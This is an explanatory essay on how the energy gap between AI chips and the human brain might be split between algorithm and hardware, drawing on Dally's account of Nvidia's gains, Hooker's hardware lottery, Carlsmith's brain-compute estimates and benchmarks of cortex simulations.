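The newest breakdown of Nvidia's progress comes from Dally's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture (2026) at the National University of Singapore. He traced a 5,000-fold rise in the speed of a single Nvidia chip over 12 years to five sources. In this table, the factor for instructions comes from his 2024 slides, and the others come from the lecture.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Which programs benefit |
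|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | Those that tolerate coarse rounding |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 | Those that mostly multiply matrices |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | Nearly all |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | Those with zeros in the right pattern |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one chip | 2 | Those that can spread over both |

The factors multiply to a 4,800-fold gain in speed. Dally's slides give a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over the same period, which implies that the chip's power use rose about fourfold. An earlier version, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), gave a total speed gain of 1,000 over ten years, including factors of 16 for number formats and 2.5 for transistors. Nearly all of the fivefold gain since then came from halving the length of the numbers again and selling two pieces of silicon as one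 chip.

Smaller transistors and the second piece of silicon, which help most programs that already run well on a GPU, contribute a factor of 6. The other three sources contribute a factor of 800. Hardware therefore contributes a factor of 4,800 if the word covers everything on the chip, but only 6 if it covers just the gains that don't depend on the program. NUS (2026), reporting on the lecture, quotes Dally as saying that more and more of the gains come from architecture instead of manufacturing. Architecture here means designing a chip around the work it is expected to do.

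The energy saved by combining operations into one instruction depends on both the chip and the program. By Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its numbers, and about 1.5 to do a 16-bit multiply-accumulate. A chip that issues one instruction per multiply-accumulate therefore uses 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) and adds the result to a third. Its 128 FLOP use about 110 picojoules, and the 30-picojoule overhead occurs only once. Programs that consist of matrix multiplications get this saving, unlike programs that do something different at every step.

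Using 4-bit numbers involves the algorithm as well as the hardware, because the 16 available values have to be fitted to the network's weights. Most weights in a trained network lie close to zero and a few lie far out, so 16 evenly spaced values covering the whole range would leave only a handful where most of the weights are. Dally's team therefore clips the range, treating every weight beyond a cutoff as the largest value allowed. This makes the outliers less accurate and the other weights more accurate, and the total error is smallest when the clipping and rounding errors are about equal. Dally puts the benefit at almost two bits, so four bits are nearly as accurate as six. Every 16 numbers also share a scale factor, which brings the real size to 4.5 bits per number.

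The Rubin chip goes further. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, describe a mode in which each weight is a 3-bit code that points to one of eight values in a small table. Each block of 512 weights shares a table, so a weight takes up 3.125 bits including its share of the table, about 30% less than in the 4-bit format. Software chooses the values beforehand, and the chip looks them up as part of the multiplication. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how well the software chooses the values and on whether developers train the model with the rounding in mind.

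The rules for cutting off outliers and choosing the eight values are algorithms, because one can write them down without mentioning a chip. The 4-bit multiplier is hardware. Neither helps much alone. On a chip from 2012, a 4-bit model would take up less memory, but every multiplication would still go through a 32-bit circuit. On the newest chip, a 32-bit program gains nothing from the 4-bit circuits. Most of the factor of 32 is therefore an interaction term, in the sense of the invented table, and engineers can check this one because they have built both systems.

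Sparsity, the skipping of multiplications by zero, is even harder to classify as algorithm or hardware. About ten years ago, Dally and his colleague Song Han showed that deleting most of a network's connections need not reduce its accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years looking for a way to make chips benefit, because scattered gaps disrupt hardware that works best on regular streams of numbers. Nvidia settled on a fixed pattern in which programmers keep two of every four weights and retrain the network to compensate, and the chip skips the other two. Dally counts this as a factor-of-two gain on every Nvidia chip since 2020.

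Ibarra and colleagues write that "nobody used it", because it meant pruning and retraining the model. That is probably an exaggeration, but if it's roughly right, the gain users saw was closer to 2,400 than to 4,800, and hardly any algorithms have used an improvement that has been in the chips for six years. Rubin instead drops half of the activations (the numbers that pass through the network) while the model is running, with no retraining. Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy. Discarding half of the attention scores changes the output, so a hardware feature has altered the procedure.

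The same question applies to brains. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and whether that silence is part of the brain's algorithm or a consequence of the energy that spikes use is a matter of definition.

### Moving the data

Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, estimated that moving data around a general-purpose chip of 2010 wasted energy by a factor of more than 1,000, ten times the figure he had given for the wires in 1990. He thought that present systems were perhaps a bit better. Sending signals off the chip adds a further energy loss of at least three orders of magnitude. He still recommended making algorithms more local.

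Dally's rule of thumb is that reading one number from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes about 5 picojoules, reading it from a large memory spread over the whole chip takes 50, and reading it from off the chip takes about ten times that. Carrying the address to the right part of the chip and the number back takes 45 of the 50 picojoules. Nearly all of the remaining 5 also goes to transport, because reading the memory cell itself takes negligible energy.

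The energy a model uses depends on how often the chip can reuse a number after fetching it. When a transformer reads a prompt, it can apply each weight to all the prompt's tokens together. When it writes an answer, it has to fetch every weight again for each token, and with a single user it uses each weight only once per fetch. With many users, the operator can group their requests and apply each weight to all of them. The energy per answer therefore falls as traffic rises, even though the model and the chips stay the same, so a split into only algorithm and hardware doesn't account for this change.

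Mead estimated the effect for a network with a trillion weights that runs 30 times a second. If the chip holds all the weights and uses each one 32 times per fetch, the network needs 1.5 watts. Keeping the weights on separate memory chips takes 10 to 100 times more power.

Engineers can also cut the traffic by reordering the work so that the chip does everything it can with a number before returning it to memory. The multiplications and the result stay the same. Dally said that in one experimental Nvidia chip designed with this in mind, most of the energy went into arithmetic. He also reported that six months of software tuning made the same Nvidia H100 chip run standard AI tests 2.5 to 3 times faster. Whether the algorithm changed depends on whether one defines it as the mathematics or as the exact sequence of steps.

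Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip it began designing in 2013, performs a sequence of operations fixed in advance. Its arithmetic units sit in a grid and pass results directly to their neighbours, so the chip seldom needs to go back to memory. Mead cites Google's claim that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as the ordinary processors and GPUs of its day. The designers could lay out the grid only because they knew which algorithm would run on it.

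A synapse is the extreme case of this idea because it stores the strength of a connection and applies it in the same place, so nothing has to be fetched. We can class this as either better hardware or a perfectly local algorithm, and in Mead's accounts that choice alone shifts two orders of magnitude of the energy gap between hardware and algorithm.

### The hardware lottery

John Hennessy, a computer architect, ends his 2026 Stanford lecture slides by saying that the easy gains from specialised chips are largely used up and that the field needs new algorithms. But researchers test new algorithms on the chips they have. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea in computing can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ideas that lose for this reason may look bad for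 decades.

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had the essential methods by the 1980s, but the processors of the time executed instructions one after another and were badly suited to them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with only a few GPUs, which Nvidia had developed for video games. Dally tells the same history from the GPU makers' side, comparing the algorithms and the data to fuel and air, and the GPU to the spark. The AlexNet paper, in a passage that Mead quotes, uses the language of luck, as Hooker does. It says that networks of this type had needed too much computation to be used on large images, but that "Luckily, current GPUs", with carefully written code, are powerful enough.

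According to Mead, Alex Krizhevsky, who built AlexNet, was supposed to be studying "capsules", small groups of units that do complicated local computations. His supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, found the existing methods unsatisfying and wanted him to work on them, but Krizhevsky preferred to get more speed out of his graphics cards. Capsule networks appeared some years later, and Hooker uses them as an example of an idea that runs tolerably on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because it departs from plain matrix multiplication.

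If Hooker is right, GPUs helped to select the transformer, so the hardware contributes to a transformer's energy use on a GPU in a way that no split between algorithm and hardware will show. An algorithm that does worse than the transformer on a GPU might do better on a machine designed for that algorithm.

One good reply is that running well on cheap, widely available machines is a real advantage, so an engineer who wants results this year is right to prefer an algorithm that does. Another is that hardware also follows algorithms. Google began its TPU after AlexNet showed what neural networks could do, and Nvidia added its matrix instruction five years after AlexNet. Designers also try not to build chips that suit only today's favourite algorithm. Dally warned against building one particular form of attention into a chip, because V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had arrived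 with a new form. He thinks matrix multiplication is different because almost every program of this kind needs it.

When an audience member in Singapore raised the hardware lottery, Dally called it a very good thing. He explained that people judge algorithms by how well they run on Nvidia's GPUs, so they write algorithms that run well on them and then buy more GPUs. Asked whether there was a way to break the pattern, he said, "Why would we want to?" He was at least half joking, but he did not dispute that the pattern exists.

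The history supports Hooker for the decades before 2012, when a method that turned out to work had to wait for suitable hardware. The evidence that something similar is happening now is much thinner. Ideas that lose out seldom get chips designed for them, so nobody knows how many would have done better with one, or by how much. The hardware lottery is a reason to distrust comparisons of algorithms made only on GPUs, but nobody can tell from it how far to correct them.

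### Programs that cannot leave their device

A program normally runs on any machine that can execute its instructions, so we can speak of the same algorithm on different hardware. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton questioned whether this portability is worthwhile, because making every copy of a chip behave identically requires very precise manufacturing and enough power to drive its transistors to clean ones and zeros. A system that instead learned to use whatever analog behaviour its own components have could run on far less power, and the components could be cheap and irregular. But what it learned would work only on that device and would be lost when the device failed. Hinton called this mortal computation. He thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts, and he took the brain to be a computer of this kind.

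The first silicon retina, built by Mead's group, produced a random pattern when it was pointed at an evenly lit surface, because no two of its transistors were quite alike. In a later version, ultraviolet light allowed charge to move onto or off an insulated gate in each pixel until all the outputs matched. The stored charges would have been useless on another chip because they corrected the flaws of that particular one.

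The main argument against mortal computation is that identical copies can share what they learn. When thousands of GPUs train a model, each works on different text, and after every batch they exchange the changes to their weights, so each learns from all the text. Devices that all differ can't do this and would have to teach each other by example, as people do, which is much slower. Hinton himself came to give this argument great weight, and in 2023 he said that digital intelligence might well be the better kind because of it. Copying also spreads the energy used in training over many more answers, which is why training adds so little to the energy of each chatbot answer, while learning adds so much to that of each half-hour of a brain's work. A mortal machine would have to save a great deal of energy in use to make up for the energy it used to learn.

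Analog hardware may not need to be mortal, either. Mead sketched a chip that stores each weight as a charge on a transistor and multiplies by letting current flow through it. He estimated that it could use up to 10,000 times less power than a digital chip running the same network. Technicians could load an existing network onto it by repeatedly reading and adjusting each weight until it is correct, which compensates for the differences between transistors. Mead lists serious drawbacks. Loading is slow and needs expensive equipment, errors build up unless the chip cleans up its signals every few layers, and nobody has tried the method on a really large network. If the method worked, the program could move between devices and keep most of the energy saving.

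The evidence for mortal computation is also slight. Hinton tested his learning procedure on small image tasks, where it did almost as well as the standard method. He ran the tests on ordinary digital computers, which weakens the claim that algorithm and hardware become inseparable. A mortal computer's weights can't leave their device, but its learning rule can be published and run on other hardware, as Hinton's was.

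If brains are mortal in this sense, "the brain's algorithm on a GPU" could mean two things. A GPU could run the brain's learning rule and learn its own weights, or it could simulate one particular brain, including the quirks of its cells. The simulation would almost certainly need far more energy, so even a researcher who knew everything about the brain would have two possible values for the same entry in the table.

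## Does counting operations settle the split?

The usual way to split the energy gap skips the table of four energies and counts operations. It credits the algorithm with any difference in how many operations the two systems need for a task, and the hardware with any difference in how much energy each operation takes:

energy gap = [machine's FLOP ÷ brain's FLOP-equivalent] × [machine's joules per FLOP ÷ brain's joules per FLOP-equivalent]

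This sounds reasonable, but nobody can measure the brain's FLOP-equivalent, and it appears in both ratios.

### The number that cancels

Suppose a machine uses F FLOP on a task, at e joules each. A person takes t seconds over the same task, and the brain does C FLOP-equivalents per second. The brain then does C × t operations on 20 × t joules, which is 20 ÷ C joules per operation. Putting this into the formula gives

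gap = [F ÷ (C × t)] × [e ÷ (20 ÷ C)] = (F × e) ÷ (20 × t)

C, the brain's operation count, cancels when the algorithm and hardware ratios are multiplied, leaving the machine's energy divided by the brain's. Setting C a thousand times too high makes the brain's algorithm look a thousand times worse and its hardware a thousand times better without changing the total, so a correct total is no evidence that the split is correct.

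Counting operations still involves the crossed cases. C × t × e is the energy a chip would need to perform the brain's operations, so it estimates E(B,G), the brain's algorithm on a GPU. The formula is the algorithm-first route with that estimate filled in. It also implies that a transformer on neurons would use F × 20 ÷ C, and with these two figures the interaction term is exactly 1 whatever C is. The method therefore assumes that an operation uses the same energy whichever algorithm it belongs to, which the history of Nvidia's chips gives little reason to believe.

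### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate C. Carlsmith used four methods and talked to more than 30 experts. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the computation needed to model the signals between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. Each event takes at least one FLOP, because a spike either arrives or doesn't, and to a first approximation it adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the voltage of the next cell. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per event, which more than covers the 40 that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar assigns to the way a synapse's effect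 changes over 20 milliseconds. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Working out when each neuron fires takes about as much computation as simulating the synapses. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, but a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, while a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives. His budgets of 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron also give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though much more detailed neuron models would raise the figure to 10^21 or beyond. He thinks learning probably fits in the same range, and that other kinds of signal, such as diffusing chemicals and electric fields, add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

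The operation count depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. Mead assumed ten spikes a second, and some other early estimates assumed a hundred. Carlsmith's lower figure rests mainly on an energy budget that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, and calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Quanta Magazine's figure of four spikes a second would exceed that budget.

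Carlsmith's second method estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. For the retina, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10^9 calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need 10^13 to 10^14. The scaling factor is between 10^3 and 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy, so the retina-based estimates for the whole brain range from 10^12 to 10^20. A similar calculation using image classifiers and the visual cortex gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, though Carlsmith calls some of its inputs "very made-up".

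The third method uses the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off to erase a bit. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could do between 10^19 and 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s, depending on how many bits each FLOP erases. This is not a strict upper limit for the brain, which need not work by ordinary FLOPs. The fourth method infers computation from how fast the brain moves information. Carlsmith found estimates from under 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s but did not vet them.

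In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He also warns that the experts he reached may lean towards low estimates.

The split requires a count of operations equivalent to what the brain does, not just a count that would be enough to do the same tasks. Carlsmith explains the difference with bridges. If the only bridge across a river is made of brick, counting its bricks shows how many are enough for a bridge, though fewer might do. If it is made of steel, one can work out how many bricks would do the same job, but the question of how many bricks it is equivalent to has no clear meaning.

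The definition of C can rule out some splits before anyone does any arithmetic. If C is the fewest FLOP/s that could do the task by any method, then for writing a page the brain's count can't be higher than the transformer's, because the transformer is one such method. The algorithm factor can therefore never favour the transformer. If C is instead the FLOP/s needed by a program that works the way a brain does, the count depends on how closely the program must imitate the brain, and the factor can be above or below 1.

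### One gap, three splits

In the page-of-writing example, the energy gap was 0.034. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, the chatbot's 0.34 Wh (1,224 joules) is enough for at most 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The table splits the gap using the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range.

| Brain's FLOP-equivalent | Power the chip needs to match it | Hardware factor | Algorithm factor | Energy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
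| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1 W | 0.05 (chip 20 times better) | 0.68 | 0.034 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 100 W | 5 (chip 5 times worse) | 0.0068 | 0.034 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10,000 W | 500 (chip 500 times worse) | 0.000068 | 0.034 |

In the first row, the transformer and the brain do about the same number of operations, and the chip uses less energy because its hardware is more efficient. In the last row, the chip's hardware is 500 times less efficient than the brain's, but the chip still uses less energy because the transformer needs 15,000 times fewer operations. Copying neurons would therefore look pointless to an engineer who believed the first row, but could look very worthwhile to one who believed the last.

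The hardware column is the same for every task, because the brain's joules per operation are always 20 ÷ C. If the gap were 1,000, as in the invented example, the algorithm column would be 20,000, 200 and 2. Therefore, anything that makes one task harder for machines than another counts as algorithm, including any trouble the chip has handling a task's memory traffic.

The example also shows that "enough" computation can be very different from "brain-like" computation. Spread over the writer's half-hour, the chatbot's operations come to at most 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range. If its page is as good as the writer's, then this task needs fewer FLOP than his lowest estimate. This doesn't refute Carlsmith, because he was asking about every task a brain can do.

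### Newer estimates

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not converged. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, though it notes that neurons are noisy and follow no simple rules, so their work doesn't translate neatly into FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, gives the literature's range as 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question "has no canonical answer". It uses the brain as a convenient unit of computing and does not claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

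Other recent figures are much higher. A table in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the human brain at 10^18 FLOP/s. IFLScience's *The Human Brain Runs on 20 Watts of Power* quotes the same number from Advait Madhavan, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That number would make the chip's hardware 5,000 times worse than the brain's. Carlsmith's survey of the literature gives 10^18 FLOP/s as the computation needed to simulate a whole brain in real time, which may be the source of the popular figure. If so, the figure measures the computation needed for a particular kind of simulation.

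The highest estimate is 6.24 × 10^18, from Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They derive it from a proposed unit of brain organisation, a sphere of neurons, and argue that it is plausible because it would put the brain's energy efficiency at up to 79% of what the Landauer limit allows. This supports the number only if one already expects the brain to run near the limit, but one estimate that Carlsmith cites has synapses and cells using 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Ma and Guo's model also gives the brain 7.48 × 10^18 bytes of storage. That is at least 10,000 times more than the 59 to 590 terabytes that Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, calculates from the number of synapses and the 4.7 bits that each seems able to hold.

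Olin-Ammentorp, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, also uses one of the lowest recent figures for the brain's activity, an average of 0.7 spikes a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 20 watts, he gets 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events a second, or 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 per joule. Mead's figure of 10^16 per joule is about 300 to 3,000 times higher, and it gives the brain a thousandfold lead over today's chips, which manage about 10^13. That lead almost disappears with Olin-Ammentorp's numbers, because his range includes 10^13.

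### How many FLOP a chip gets from a joule

Like C, the table's 10^13 FLOP per joule is uncertain. It is a rounded peak figure for 4-bit arithmetic. For 16-bit arithmetic, *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* gives 3.6 × 10^11 for Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and 7.8 × 10^11 for its A100 of 2020. At the A100's efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would take 1.3 kilowatts, and the hardware factor in the middle row would be 64 instead of 5.

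The fair number format for the comparison depends on how finely a synapse can set its strength. The estimates that Carlsmith collects run from a quarter of a bit to nearly five bits or more, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. If he is right, a 4-bit figure somewhat favors the chip. Olin-Ammentorp found that most of the 170 AI chips he examined fall short of 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, his low estimate for the brain, while some that use 4- or 8-bit numbers approach or pass it.

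### 200 kilowatts or 250 watts

The blog post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* divided Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule and concluded that simulating a brain would take 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times what a brain uses. A reader objected that a single A100 can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 250 watts. He also preferred 10^14 for the brain because he thought the upper end of Carlsmith's range was mostly padding. On his figures, the simulation needs about 25 watts, roughly the same as the brain.

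Most of this disagreement is about silicon, which engineers can measure. The post's author traced his figure of 5 × 10^9 to a list of supercomputers. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* reports that supercomputers built between 2012 and 2016 did 3 to 8 × 10^9 FLOP per joule with 64-bit numbers. The post's author thought the two figures differed mainly because the supercomputer figure covers operations on arbitrary numbers fetched from memory, while the GPU figure covers operations inside large matrix multiplications. He agreed that the GPU was closer to the right comparison and added a note to the post.

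He was probably right to concede, but the GPU's figure applies only if someone can arrange the brain's algorithm as matrix multiplications that use each weight many times per fetch from memory. Otherwise, fetching the weights uses most of the energy. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell on LessWrong, estimates that a GPU would use almost 3 kilojoules to read every weight of a brain-sized network from its memory chips once. Doing that 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, more than the figure the reader objected to. Doing it once a second, closer to the rate at which real synapses receive spikes, would take 3 kilowatts. So even a chip's joules per FLOP depend on the brain's algorithm, which nobody knows.

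Storage causes a similar problem. Carlsmith assumes the computer has all the memory it needs, but the largest of the 170 systems in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take 200 to 2,000 of them to hold as much as a brain. One chip might supply the FLOP/s for a brain, but storing it would still take hundreds. Cannell notes that such a cluster could run about a thousand copies at once, although it would still use far more energy per copy than a brain does.

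*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* also used its 200-kilowatt figure to argue against double counting, and that argument survives the correction. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, had multiplied Carlsmith's estimate by a further factor centred on 1,000, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. The post replied that a FLOP-equivalent already converts the work of neurons into the work of chips, so applying the efficiency penalty again would turn 200 kilowatts into 200 megawatts. This is correct for energy. However, Cotra had other reasons for the factor, including that present models need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and accounting for that is not double counting.

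### Which synaptic events count?

Cannell thinks the plausible range for the brain is much narrower than Carlsmith's. He assumes that a synapse is active about once every two seconds and that each event is worth fewer than ten operations, and he arrives at 10^14 to 10^15 multiply-adds a second. He bases this partly on an argument about the physical limits on synapses. At two FLOP per multiply-add, the chip would need 20 to 200 watts, so the hardware factor would lie between 1 and 10.

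Critics questioned the meaning of this number more than its size. One argued that nobody has shown that thinking requires any of these events in particular, and that much of a brain may be as dispensable as the connections engineers prune from trained networks. Cannell answered that people don't treat chips this way. Nvidia rates a GPU by the operations it can do, and a program that wastes them doesn't lower the rating. By the same rule, the number of events describes the brain's hardware, even if its software uses them badly.

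Suppose the brain does 10^15 FLOP-equivalents a second but thought needs a tenth of them. Under Cannell's rule, C is 10^15, the chip is 5 times less efficient than the brain's hardware, and the waste counts against the brain's algorithm. Under his critic's rule, C is 10^14 and the chip needs only 10 watts, which makes it twice as efficient as the brain's hardware, while the brain's algorithm looks ten times better than it did under Cannell's rule. The chip and the brain's hardware are equally efficient when C is 2 × 10^14, well inside the range both sides were discussing, so the rule for counting waste can determine which hardware looks more efficient.

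Cannell's rule is consistent, but it compares a chip's maximum with a brain's average. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* mentions the option of counting one FLOP each time a neuron or a connection could fire. At the theoretical maximum of 500 spikes a second, that gives 5 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. No brain could supply the energy for that rate, but few programs reach a chip's peak speed either.

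Smaller choices of the same kind also change the count. A synapse releases neurotransmitter for only about one spike in five, so counting releases instead of arriving spikes divides the number of events by five. Simulations often raise the count by updating every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, which takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Carlsmith leaves the updates without a spike out of his budget and regards them as an engineering problem. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness of release for something complicated. If it does, failed releases would be part of the computation too.

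A larger choice is whether to count neurons at all. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives the example of a ring of perhaps 30 neurons whose only job is to produce a steady rhythm. On Carlsmith's budgets, modelling them could take up to 30 million FLOP/s. A programmer who knew what the ring was for would write one line that computes a sine wave, and running it a thousand times a second would take tens of thousands of FLOP/s. Either program could be called the brain's algorithm. The post concludes that a computer running the brain's methods directly should need far fewer FLOP than one imitating its cells. This is persuasive for a rhythm, but nobody knows how much of the brain can be described so simply.

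Counting operations would be more informative if brains and language models did the same thing in the same way. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a reader claimed that they do, at least for language, with the cortex using a larger and sparser version of the circuit that a language model packs tightly. He called this uncontroversial, but the reply listed several researchers who would disagree, including Josh Tenenbaum, Jeff Hawkins and Steven Pinker. If the claim is true, a FLOP in a language model and a synaptic event in the cortex are at least steps in the same procedure, and their ratio gives some information about efficiency. Otherwise, the ratio compares two different ways of doing a job.

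### What would narrow the range

Carlsmith's estimate for synaptic signalling spans four orders of magnitude, one from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the FLOP per event. Neuroscientists could in principle settle the first two by counting, but the firing rate is hard to measure because electrodes tend to pick up active cells. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

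Measuring the FLOP per event will take a different kind of experiment. The retina is the obvious place to start, because researchers know roughly what it does and can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out. Estimates for the retina still differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Researchers could shrink a network that reproduces the retina's output until it fails, which would show how few FLOP the retina's task needs. The result would not transfer easily to the rest of the brain, since the retina is more specialised and changes less with experience.

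A working simulation of a whole nervous system would be a better test, because researchers could remove details one at a time and see which ones the behaviour depends on. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that for at least some tasks the brain's method may be close to the best possible and use most of the brain's resources. If someone could identify such a task, researchers could use the brain's operation count to learn a good deal about the minimum the task requires.

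More data alone may not be enough, though. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose every transistor they could observe and alter. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

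## What would each algorithm cost on the other's hardware?

On paper, the brain's algorithm would need about 100 watts on a GPU, if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough and the chip reaches its peak of 10^13 FLOP per joule. The models of brain tissue that neuroscientists have run on GPUs and other chips use far more electricity than that. Nobody has built a transformer out of neurons, so any estimate of its energy use has to start from what neurons can and can't do.

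### A square millimetre of cortex

The usual benchmark is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each model neuron is little more than a voltage that decays towards a resting value, rises or falls when a spike arrives, and resets after it crosses a threshold. For every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, the computer updates all the voltages, finds which neurons fired, looks up their synapses, and adds the strength of each synapse to the receiving neuron's input.

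Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, ran the model on several Nvidia GPUs. A V100, a data-centre GPU, took 22 seconds to simulate 10 seconds of activity. They had no V100 they could connect to a power meter, so they estimated its energy use at 470 nanojoules (nJ) per synaptic event. On a Jetson TX2, a 15-watt board, they measured 300 nJ.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects a decade of results from attempts to run this model faster and with less energy. The table adds a newer result from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), obtained on four IPUs, chips made by Graphcore that keep all their data in memory beside the processor cores. The last column assumes the model's usual activity of about 960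 million synaptic events a second.

| Machine | Speed compared with living tissue | Energy per synaptic event | Energy per second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 servers with ordinary processors (2018) | 2.5 times slower | 9,900 nJ | 9,500 J |
| One V100 GPU (2018) | about 2 times slower | 470 nJ | 450 J |
| One RTX 4090 GPU (2023) | 3.7 times faster | 74 nJ | 71 J |
| 35 reprogrammable chips (2023) | 20 times faster | 48 nJ | 46 J |
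| Four IPUs (2026) | 22.7 times faster | 13 nJ | 13 J |

The IPU's lead is smaller than it looks because its figure covers only the chips, while the others are measurements or estimates at the wall socket. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons directly, reach about the same level. The upper bound for a cut-down version of the model on Heidelberg's BrainScaleS system is 12 nJ.

Living tissue uses much less power. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) gives a figure of 3.09 watts for the grey matter of the human cortex, spread across 16.3 billion neurons. At that rate, 77,169 neurons use about 15 microwatts. The IPUs use 860,000 times as much, and the RTX 4090 uses nearly 5 million times as much.

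These ratios are probably too high. The 3.09 watts cover only energy that reaches the cells as ATP, and the tissue burns more fuel than that. The model's neurons also fire 3.2 times a second, which is 20 times Lennie's estimate for the cortex, and a model that fired less often would use less energy. Senk and colleagues compare the energy of single synaptic events. They take a figure of 19 to 760 femtojoules (fJ, or 10^-15 J) for a living synapse from an earlier study, *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*. At 13 nJ, the chips use 17,000 to 690,000 times as much. Senk and colleagues say that a gap of five to six orders of magnitude would remain even at 10 nJ, but their range for biology gives 4.1 to 5.7.

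Kwabena Boahen, a bioengineer at Stanford, made an earlier comparison of this kind in 2014. As reported in Abate's *Stanford scientists create circuit board modeled on the human brain*, a mouse's cortex works 9,000 times faster than a simulation of it on a personal computer, and the computer draws 40,000 times more power. The simulation therefore uses 360 million times the energy for the same stretch of activity. That is within a factor of two of the figure for the servers in the table's first row, which is about 650 million.

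The energy per event fell about 750-fold in the eight years from the servers to the IPUs, and researchers can't easily divide this gain between hardware and software either. Senk and colleagues call the shares unclear because most new results replaced both at once. Schöfmann and colleagues think the gains largely followed the hardware. But Knight and Nowotny found that the benefit of a new chip depends on the program. Their cortex model ran about twice as fast on the V100 as on a GPU from 2013, while another model, whose synapses change with use, ran more than ten times as fast.

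### Whole brains on supercomputers

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. An earlier simulation, the Digital Brain, had the same number of neurons but 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs.

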